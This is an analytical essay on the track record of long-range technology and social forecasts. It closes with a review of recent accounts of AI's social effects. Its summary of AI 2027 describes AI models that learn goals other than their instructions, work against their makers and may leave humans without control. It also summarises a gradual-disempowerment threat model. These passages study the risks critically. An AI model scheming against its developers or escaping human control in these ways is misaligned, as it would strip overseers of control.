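Barlow also promised a "civilization of the Mind" that would be more humane and fair than the world that governments had made. This is too vague to test because he named nothing that anyone could measure. The hope that the internet would spread democracy can be tested, and the record so far is poor. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocratic governments in 2024, up from about half in 2004. Much of that rise comes from V-Dem's decision to reclassify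 India. Nobody has shown that the internet caused the rise, but its spread to most of humanity clearly did not prevent it.

The pessimists also made mistakes. In a discussion organised by the Social Science Research Council, Karpf, Jackson and Miller recall that the writer Malcolm Gladwell argued in 2010 that social media could not support serious political change. Months later, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used it as they brought down their rulers. Western journalists then gave the internet most of the credit and ignored years of dangerous organising by local activists. By 2021 an Egyptian general had taken power and Tunisia's president had suspended parliament. The new tools had helped people remove a government but not keep the next one democratic.

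### Cairncross and the death of distance

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, was more careful than Toffler or Barlow. *The Death of Distance* (1997) began with an undisputed trend, the falling price of long-distance calls. She correctly predicted that distance would stop affecting the cost of communicating. She expected the effects to shape society over the first half of the twenty-first century, so any verdict on them is still provisional.

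Her main prediction was that companies would be able to put any work done on a screen wherever they liked, and some did. India built an industry on writing software and answering telephones for foreign companies, and Americans now work about a quarter of their paid days at home. About a fifth of American office space was empty in 2024.

But the best-paid work became more concentrated in a few cities. The Brookings Institution found that five American metropolitan areas (Boston, San Diego, San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle) accounted for more than 90 per cent of the growth in the country's most research-intensive industries between 2005 and 2017. Cheap communication may have contributed, because a software company in San Francisco that can sell to the whole world gains more from hiring the best programmers, many of whom live nearby. Electricity had favoured big cities in a similar way in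 Gifford Pinchot's time. Working close together also has advantages that video calls have not fully replaced. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at one large company got more comments on their code when their whole team worked in the same building.

Cairncross expected easier movement to make taxation harder, because people could earn a living anywhere and countries would have to compete for them. Governments did cut corporate tax rates, and some multinationals moved their profits to low-tax countries. But in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, average tax revenue rose from about 32 per cent of national income in the mid-1990s to about 34 per cent in 2023. Most people didn't move, and governments could still tax their wages and spending.

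Unlike many of her contemporaries, she correctly expected the internet to produce both more small firms and more giants. The economist David Autor and four colleagues found that the biggest American companies gained market share in most industries between 1982 and 2012, and in retailing the share of the top four roughly doubled. This trend began before the internet, so the internet can't be the only cause.

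The internet companies are the clearest example of the difference between what a network makes possible and who gains power from it. Almost anyone can now publish a video or open a shop online, as Toffler and Barlow hoped, but a few companies largely control how viewers and customers find them. Google handles about nine in ten of the world's searches, and more than three billion people use one of Meta's services every day. A service like Facebook becomes more useful as more people join, so users have good reason to stay with the largest one. Karpf argues that technology forecasters keep going wrong because they don't ask how people who already have power will respond, or how the need to make money will change an invention. That criticism fits Barlow and Toffler well but is less fair to Cairncross.

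### Omissions and verdicts

Bell's largest omission, which he later acknowledged and tried to correct, was the movement of women into paid work. He also gave little warning of the growing pay gap between people with and without degrees, although his theory implied that education would become more valuable. Lasch pointed out in 1973 that American companies were moving production to countries with cheap labour. Bell said much less about this shift, which became one of the reasons manufacturing shrank.

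Toffler and Barlow both missed the rise of a few very large internet companies. Barlow warned only about governments and did not foresee that private companies would set and enforce most of the rules about what people can say online.

| Claim, with the date used for scoring | Kind | Simple baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLuhan: electronic media turn the world into a global village (no date) | End-state | Most people's ties stay local | Too vague to decide |
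| McLuhan: people across the world follow the same events live (2000) | Capability | Satellite television keeps spreading | Right, like the baseline |
| McLuhan: electronic media and hovercraft make the wheel and the highway obsolete (2000) | Capability | Driving keeps increasing | Wrong |
| Bell: professional and technical workers become the largest occupational group (2000) | Trend | Clerks stay ahead | Right |
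| Bell: universities and theoretical knowledge replace the firm as the centre of innovation (2000) | Mechanism | Companies do most research | Partly right |
| Bell: political decisions and planning gain over the market (2000) | Power | The balance stays as in 1973 | Wrong |
| Toffler: a large share of work moves into the home (2010) | Trend | About 2 per cent work at home | Wrong |
| Toffler: mass media break up into smaller audiences (2010) | Trend | Three networks keep most viewers | Right |
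| Toffler: nation-states lose power to international bodies and regions (2010) | Power | National governments keep their powers | Partly right |
| Barlow: governments cannot enforce their laws online (2024) | Power | States regulate the internet as they did radio | Wrong |
| Barlow: anyone can speak online without fear of coercion (2024) | Power | Governments that punish speech go on doing so | Wrong |
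| Barlow: a fairer "civilization of the Mind" (no date) | End-state | Online life is about as fair as the rest | Too vague to decide |
| Cairncross: distance stops affecting the cost of communication (2024) | Capability | Call prices keep falling | Right, like the baseline |
| Cairncross: companies can put screen-based work anywhere (2024, provisional) | Mechanism | Office work stays in the same cities | Partly right |
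| Cairncross: freedom to move makes it harder for governments to tax (2024, provisional) | Power | Tax stays near 32 per cent of national income | Wrong |

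## Studies that counted past predictions, 1976 to 2025

To estimate a base rate, researchers have to collect many predictions, including the dull and forgotten ones, and score them all by one rule. Several have tried this since the 1970s. They mostly counted predictions about devices, but some of their results are also relevant to social change.

### Wise on American predictions from 1890 to 1940

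Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Counting the incomplete ones as successes is generous, because every prediction was at least 36 years old by 1976.

Wise also found that general technical expertise had at best a weak connection with accuracy, and that expertise in the field concerned had none. An electrical engineer's prediction about electric power was apparently no more likely to come true than a chemist's. People who predicted that things would stay the same did no better or worse than people who predicted change, so "no change" is not a safe bet over several decades. William Goode, for example, assumed that the western family of 1963 would last, and it did not.

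Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since it is much easier to establish that television exists than that it changed family life. But the finding fits William Ogburn's experience with aircraft and the results of later studies.

### Pool on the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied a single invention in more depth. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he and his students collected predictions people made about the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War. He was less interested in what share came true than in which ways of thinking had worked.

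Some of the best predictions came from the telephone business. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two fixed points, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would one day join homes, shops and factories through a central office, and would also join the central offices of different cities. William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, also knew the technology well, but he told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain, which had plenty of messenger boys, needed the telephone less than America did.

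Pool concluded that the successful forecasters had combined technical knowledge with a realistic idea of who would pay for the service. Ogburn left out the question of who would pay when he predicted the effects of the family plane. However, Bell and his colleagues could also help make their predictions come true, as Gifford Pinchot's circle did with electricity on farms, so their record may exaggerate their foresight.

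The telephone also had opposite effects at the same time. It helped companies fill skyscrapers with office workers, because without it messengers would have crowded the lifts, and it helped businesses and families move to the suburbs. Someone who had predicted either effect could have found evidence for it, so a simple verdict of right or wrong is less informative. Pool's conclusions also come from one invention that succeeded, and he had no fixed scoring rule that another researcher could apply to the same predictions.

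### Albright on Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to score the list. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, on which 1 meant "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet" and 5 "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

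About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. About 80 per cent passed in computing and communications, but only about half or fewer did in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health and defence. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

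Albright attributes the difference to computing power already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which let forecasters extend the trend. This is plausible, but he worked it out after seeing which forecasts had succeeded, and one field where forecasts did well, in one book, is little evidence. Alvin Toffler and others also extended trends in travel speeds, but those trends soon stopped.

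Muehlhauser was more interested in how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They said in the book that they probably agreed with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts on the list. Suppose they gave each forecast a 90 per cent chance of coming true, and that the forecasts succeeded or failed independently. They should then have got about 90 right, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.

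A score of 45 is fifteen standard deviations too low. This calculation assumes that forecasts fail independently, but forecasts that depend on the same trend tend to fail together. Bad luck could therefore explain more of the shortfall, though it is unlikely to explain most of it.

Their sentence is ambiguous, though, because people can agree that an innovation is likely without giving it a 90 per cent chance. Muehlhauser chose the stricter reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought every item on the main list was more likely than every item on this one, they gave each of the 100 a chance above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener may not have been that precise, but even at 70 per cent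 each they would have been badly overconfident.

Muehlhauser points out two other weaknesses in the count. Some forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, were so loose that the judges disagreed about them. And nobody in 1967 had asked other informed people about the same 100 items, so there is no simple baseline. A forecast of "multiple applications for lasers", among the four best-rated, probably seemed obvious seven years after the first laser.

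### Tetlock on political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by collecting the forecasts himself. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them over about two decades.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of the questions. In one, forecasters predicted whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of a country's budget over the next ten years. These three answers covered every outcome, so Tetlock knew that random guessing would be right a third of the time.

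Tetlock measured calibration, which compares the probabilities someone states with how often the events happen. If an expert gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance and six happen, the gap is 0.2 and the calibration score is 0.2² = 0.04, where zero is perfect. A cautious expert can score well by always giving the historical average, so Tetlock also measured whether people gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not.

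On average, the experts did little better than random guessing. Simple rules, such as assuming the latest trend would continue, did better, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate than well-read people from other fields, much as Wise had found.

How people reasoned made more difference. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term forecasts about their own specialism, perhaps because they knew enough to find support for whatever their big idea implied. Experts whom journalists often consulted also tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

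Grand theorists are hedgehogs almost by definition, and influential ones are in demand, so these results suggest that the theories people hear most about will be worse than average. But Tetlock's "long-term" results came mostly from forecasts three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance without reaching it, and by less than he had assumed, so the results don't show, as readers often claim, that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years.

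In 2023, Tetlock and several colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, on subjects they had chosen that change slowly. Specialists did better than other forecasters at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would change. Knowledge therefore seems to help with some long-range political questions, though it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

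### Forecasts from governments and research institutes

Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger count of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including United Nations projections, NASA studies and *The Year 2000*. Her team could check only 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the stated date. A prediction made in 1967 for 2000 looked 33 years ahead, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1990 and 2010.

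Even with that much leeway, only 152 of the 435 predictions succeeded, or 35 per cent. Kahn and Wiener got 12 out of 32 right, somewhat worse than their score from Albright's panel. Forecasters did best on population, with 56 right out of 135, and worst on the economy, with 17 out of 91. Technology came in between, with 47 out of 128.

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method did better. But expert opinion succeeded in 17 per cent of the cases in her statistical test, which showed only that this rate was not significantly worse than guessing. Forecasts about the economy also fell slightly short of 21 per cent. The benchmark is doubtful because it assumes that the event will happen within a 59-year window, and Muehlhauser did not find it convincing.

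The comparison between methods has a similar problem. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those from expert opinion 16 per cent, before Mullins removed outliers. But the only expert forecasts she could check in quantity came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and some of them were peculiar. One was that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The low success rate for expert opinion may mostly reflect the quality of that report.

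Other counts of long-range technology forecasts vary widely. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites an earlier study by the group Mullins worked with, in which only 14 per cent of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) reports that at least 76 per cent of military technology forecasts were accurate, with the exact figure depending on how accuracy is defined. The difference probably reflects the choice of documents and scoring rules at least as much as the skill of the forecasters.

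### Social scientists forecast social change

Tetlock's experts mostly forecast government policy, economic growth and elections. In a study published in 2023, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues tested social scientists' forecasts about their own subjects, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias in the United States.

The organisers ran two tournaments. In the first, 86 teams received several years of past data and submitted 359 forecasts, each with a value for each of the next twelve months. In the second, six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 new or updated forecasts. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with simple statistical methods, such as assuming that a series would stay at its historical average or continue in a straight line.

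To compare subjects measured in different units, they divided the average size of a forecast's errors by the average change from one month to the next in the past data:

score = average forecast error ÷ average past monthly change.

If a measure of polarisation usually moved by 2 points a month and a team missed by 3 points on average, the team would score 1.5. Lower scores are better.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple methods or the combined forecasts of the public. The more accurate teams tended to have published research on the subject, to come from several disciplines and to use simple models based on past data. The teams chose their own methods, so this comparison can't show that a less accurate team would improve by copying a more accurate one.

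The first tournament began in the spring of 2020, during the Covid pandemic. Forecasts over decades nearly always cover some kind of upheaval, so the pandemic is a weak reason to call the test unfair. Authors like Daniel Bell and Clark Kerr had a much harder task than these teams, who had good data and precise questions and had to look only a year ahead.

### The dispute over futurists

Grand theorists are more like futurists, who make sweeping predictions about the coming decades, than like academics who forecast monthly figures. Two attempts in 2022 to score futurists' predictions reached almost opposite conclusions.

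In one study, the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions that three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their non-fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked for the study. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that people are hopeless at long-range prediction. He chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three" of the genre, and they owed their fame to their stories rather than to successful forecasts.

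Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). Few predictions had dates, so Arb usually gave the undated ones the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) summed up the writers as not great but not terrible. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky was least impressed by Heinlein and most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014.

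The programmer and essayist Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list, and found that all of them had poor records. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 per cent. He thought much of Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock* was too vague to score. Like Tetlock, Luu blamed a habit of applying one or two big ideas to everything, and he added that most of these writers knew their subjects only superficially.

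The studies disagree partly because they assessed different people. Professional futurists attract attention with bold claims, while the novelists' non-fiction also contains safe ones, such as Heinlein's prediction that nobody would travel through time. Some other forecasters look even better than the novelists. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, Paul Crabtree found that about 80 per cent of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right. But that is a lenient standard, and Wells is famous partly because he predicted so much correctly.

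The results also depend on how near misses are counted. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb scored as ambiguous or a near miss. Luu objected that near misses are still misses. The next table applies different rules to Arb's scores for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous claims and near misses | Right, counting them as misses | Right among difficult claims, leaving them out |
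|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 35% (23 of 66) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 40% (129 of 325) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 28% (19 of 67) | 6% (1 of 17) |

The stricter rule lowers the scores, but they remain well above the scores Luu gave his futurists. Luu also read the predictions more strictly and refused to score many that Arb had accepted. For example, Asimov wrote in the 1980s that the harm from waste and pollution would become more obvious and harder to bear. Arb scored this as right, but Luu would not have counted it, because it only says that an existing trend will continue. It would be reasonable to score it as right while noting that the baseline was right too.

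Whether one of Clarke's predictions was right depends on what he meant. In 1964 he wrote that within perhaps fifty years people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb scored the prediction as right, and Karnofsky agreed, assuming Clarke meant a business call. If Clarke meant that a business would lose nothing by moving to Tahiti, he was wrong, since much of the best-paid work has become more concentrated in a few large cities. Scorers also disagreed about the prediction's difficulty. It first qualified as difficult, then dropped to 3 out of 5, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake.

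A good score also means less when the predictions were safe. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something extreme. His record shows excellent judgement about which claims to doubt, but it gives little idea of what the future will look like. Kurzweil's few successes on Luu's list were also mostly safe predictions, such as economic growth continuing without a collapse, so they do little to support his theory of accelerating progress.

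Scores for Kurzweil's predictions vary widely. An admirer counted 115 of 147 as right and another 12 as essentially right, for a score of 86 per cent. Karnofsky cites two volunteer assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. The volunteers rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but for 2019 they rated almost three times as many false as true. These assessments used different lists of predictions and different rules, so they can't all measure the same thing.

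Luu's figures also have weaknesses. He did most of the scoring alone, stopped partway through Kaku's book, and chose his examples of good forecasters from memory. But he was right that a percentage means little until readers have seen the predictions behind it. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear standard for "fine" and invites readers to look at the lists. On a separate question, he argues that today's forecasts about AI are more careful than anything the novelists wrote.

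Karnofsky and Luu wanted the scores for different purposes. If four in ten of an author's surprising predictions come true, the next one is worth taking seriously as a possibility, as Karnofsky suggests. But it would be a mistake to build a plan that depends on it, and Luu's criticism applies fully to authors who present such predictions as near certainties.

### Scoring with language models

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason such studies are rare. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a study for Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, Spicer tested whether language models could do some of this work. He gave OpenAI's o1 model one newspaper article by Asimov and asked it to list the predictions about technology, then had a model score them using Arb's three categories.

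Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model listed 15. Spicer matched ten predictions across the two lists, and the model gave seven of these the same score as Arb had. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The agreement also partly reflects Spicer's changes to his instructions, which he made to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's.

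Models have improved a lot since o1, and they could probably now find nearly all the explicit predictions in a long book. Scoring obscure authors as well as famous ones would then take much less work. People would still have to decide on scoring rules, such as whether a near miss counts, and on what Clarke meant by doing business from Tahiti. But a model could score the same predictions under several sets of rules to show how much the result changes.

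Two of the four predictions the model missed were about society: that fertility would fall towards replacement level, and that governments would adopt policies to reduce births. Spicer suspects the model left them out because he had asked only for predictions related to technology.

### How many of the predictions were structural

Most of the other studies also included few or no structural claims. All of Albright's 100 forecasts were about technical innovations. Arb excluded predictions unrelated to technology, but it did separate claims about what technology could do from claims about its interaction with the economy or culture. Subtracting the claims about what technology could do from Karnofsky's totals gives the scores for the claims about the economy or culture, excluding near misses.

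| Writer | Claims about what technology can do | Claims about technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% right (11 of 15) | 32% right (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% right (85 of 167) | 40% right (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% right (14 of 34) | 19% right (5 of 26) |
| All three | 51% right (110 of 216) | 35% right (61 of 173) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. The gap remains if Arb's near misses are counted as misses, with 42 per cent of predictions correct for technology and 31 per cent for the rest. Wise found the same pattern among different authors from an earlier period. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count, similarly concludes that futurists have shown little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of technology.

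Some structural claims are easier to get right than others. Population forecasts did better than technology forecasts in Mullins's study, while economic forecasts did much worse. Populations change slowly, and most of the people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. Forecasters can use this continuity to predict the size of an age group, but they have much less of it to use when predicting who will control industry.

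These studies suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of precise, dated structural claims come true. The range is rough because the studies used different rules and none took a random sample of social predictions. It also leaves out most of what grand theorists wrote. Mullins accepted only forecasts with a clear date and specific wording, and Muehlhauser found that many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. Tetlock's questions about borders and governments come closest to claims about who will gain power, but each one covers a single country. Nobody has yet established a base rate for claims that a whole class will gain power or that society will settle into a new order.

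## What current accounts of AI's social effects predict, 2024 to December 2026

Most influential accounts of AI since 2024 depend on claims about which group will gain power or what kind of society will result. Five of them cover much of the range of opinion. One predicts abundance, another a struggle with AI for control, a third institutions that no longer need people, a fourth an economy in which nearly all income goes to owners, and a fifth slow, familiar change. Most of the five also make shorter-term predictions about capabilities, jobs or output, some of which can already be tested.

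### Amodei on abundance and lost jobs

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gains if people believe that AI will matter enormously, but he also sees new models before the public does. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks at anything a person could do on a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

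Amodei's mechanism starts from an idea in economics. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He applies this to biology as follows:

1. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress.
2. A few researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This suggests that the shortage is of ingenuity.
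3. Millions of AI researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.
4. They could not go a hundred times as fast, because cells grow at their own speed and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

He concludes that biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, including the prevention or cure of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. He admits that nobody could confirm the doubling within that time.

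Amodei becomes less confident as his predictions move further from laboratory science. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within the same period. He calls economic growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries a "dream scenario", and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. He thinks somebody was bound to build the technology, which makes him close to a determinist about it, but he is not a determinist about politics.

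His second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January 2026 and is mostly about AI's dangers. He gave powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. He repeated a 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, even as the economy grew unusually fast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put massive job loss first in its list of his warnings.

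Amodei accepts that earlier machines did not cause lasting unemployment. When machines did 90 per cent of the work on a farm, people could do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and when machines did nearly everything, farm workers moved to factories. He gives four reasons to expect AI to be different. It is improving faster than people can retrain. It affects finance, consulting and law at once, so a graduate who loses one kind of job can't easily move to a similar one. It has been overtaking less able workers first, and it is harder for people to change their ability than their trade. Companies also train each new model on the tasks that the last one failed, so people may not keep the remaining tenth of the work for long.

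Amodei also argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the population, so citizens who lose their economic leverage may lose their political influence too. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 per cent of American output, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing.

Amodei's jobs forecast is hard to score as worded. The claim that AI "could displace" jobs would be true even if no jobs were lost. He changes the phrase to "will disrupt" in a footnote, and he says that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Most readers still took it as a forecast. A fair version is that about half of the entry-level office jobs of 2025 will be gone by 2030.

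### AI that speeds up AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story about an invented American company called OpenBrain. They wrote it as a forecast and said their goal was accuracy.

The main mechanism is a loop in which AI improves the methods for building AI. They measure it with a "progress multiplier". At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual speed. With a multiplier of 10, total progress is therefore

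0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as normal.

In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March, and by December it is much better than the best person at every intellectual task.

*AI 2027* describes a company that trains its models by rewarding results that look good, but can check honesty only in narrow areas such as well-defined coding tasks. The models therefore learn goals that differ from their written instructions. Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027, and China stays so close behind that the company's leaders are afraid to stop. In October an employee leaks evidence that the newest model is working against its makers, and the government sets up an oversight committee. The scenario then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown"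 ending, and people keep control only in the second.

The dates in *AI 2027* are uncertain. It now carries a note that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, had a median estimate of 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman programmer. The five also thought that going from a near-human AI engineer to AI that is superhuman at everything could take anywhere from a fifth as long as in the story to five times as long.

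In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific story can be useful even if it is improbable. If a story needs six developments, each with an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. It would therefore be unfair to call the whole forecast wrong because one episode failed, or right because the early episodes happened.

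### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any sudden takeover or any AI that schemes against them. They begin with someone buying a cup of coffee. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it because the customer has money, and most customers have money because the economy needs their work. In the United States, consumers' spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. The argument then goes as follows:

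1. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither could run without them.
2. Companies replace workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and which carries fewer legal obligations. Companies that refuse lose to those that don't. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon supply, so replacing people becomes still more attractive.
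3. Consumers get a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to please them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.
4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so voters can't easily use the state to repair the economy.
5. Eventually people cannot direct resources or influence events.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of this outcome. In the mild version, people are comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a state income, but the economy mostly serves purposes other than their own. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

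Kulveit and colleagues mainly make claims about mechanisms, power and end states, none of them dated, and state their confidence as a "substantial risk". They describe workers' share of income as very stable for over a century, but on official American measures it has drifted down since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work. A further small fall would therefore be as consistent with that trend as with their theory.

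Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this is technological determinism with some social science added. He points out that every feedback in the scenario makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people will interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most powerful AI exists. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social break caused by the expectation of such AI.

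Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and their fourth step is meant to explain why it might fail. But Jedlička's criticism has historical support. In 1935, for example, Congress acted to break up the electricity holding companies. His own alternative is harder to test, because he expects the future to branch, reverse or jump, and it is hard to think of a history that would not fit.

### Income that goes to owners

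The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a narrower argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In the past, when owners built up machines faster than the workforce grew, each worker had more equipment and so became more productive. Wages rose, while an extra machine earned its owner less. This limited how far income could shift towards owners. If AI and robots can do everything that workers do, owners no longer need people to run the extra machines, and the limit disappears.

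A simple example shows the effect. Suppose workers start with 60 per cent of income and owners with 40. Machines then become perfect substitutes for workers and increase by 5 per cent a year, while the number of workers and their pay stay the same. After *t* years the workers' share is

60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 1.05ᵗ).

This comes to 36 per cent after 20 years and 12 per cent after 50. The workers are no poorer than before, but the economy has grown more than fivefold and they have received none of the growth.

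Ownership may also become more concentrated. If two families both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, and one saves 80 per cent of its income while the other saves 40 per cent, their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year. After 30 years the first family's wealth has roughly tripled relative to the second's. Trammell and Patel conclude that the people who are richest when machines replace labour, or their heirs, will eventually own almost everything unless governments tax capital heavily. They think all countries would probably have to do so at once, because owners can move their capital.

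One reply comes from earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. When machines make something very efficiently, it becomes cheap, and people spend more of their income on whatever machines still do badly. Farming, for example, became a tiny part of rich economies because it grew so efficient. Workers could therefore keep a large share of income as long as some important tasks still needed them. Others reply that customers will pay for human nurses, teachers and performers even if machines are as good, or that fortunes will break up as heirs spend them and new companies overtake old ones.

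The first reply fails if no such tasks are left, which Trammell and Patel assume from the start. So the disagreement is mostly about how complete automation will be and how much people care who serves them. The argument also depends on human owners staying in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because AI may make too many decisions too quickly for owners to supervise.

### Slow diffusion

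Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with all of these accounts about how fast AI will change society. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Progress in the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

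"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that change will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users and regulators will insist on testing. It also points out that many people who have tried AI hardly use it. In one American survey, 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The paper concludes that the large economic and social effects will take decades. On power, it predicts that people and organisations will keep control, and that more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI.

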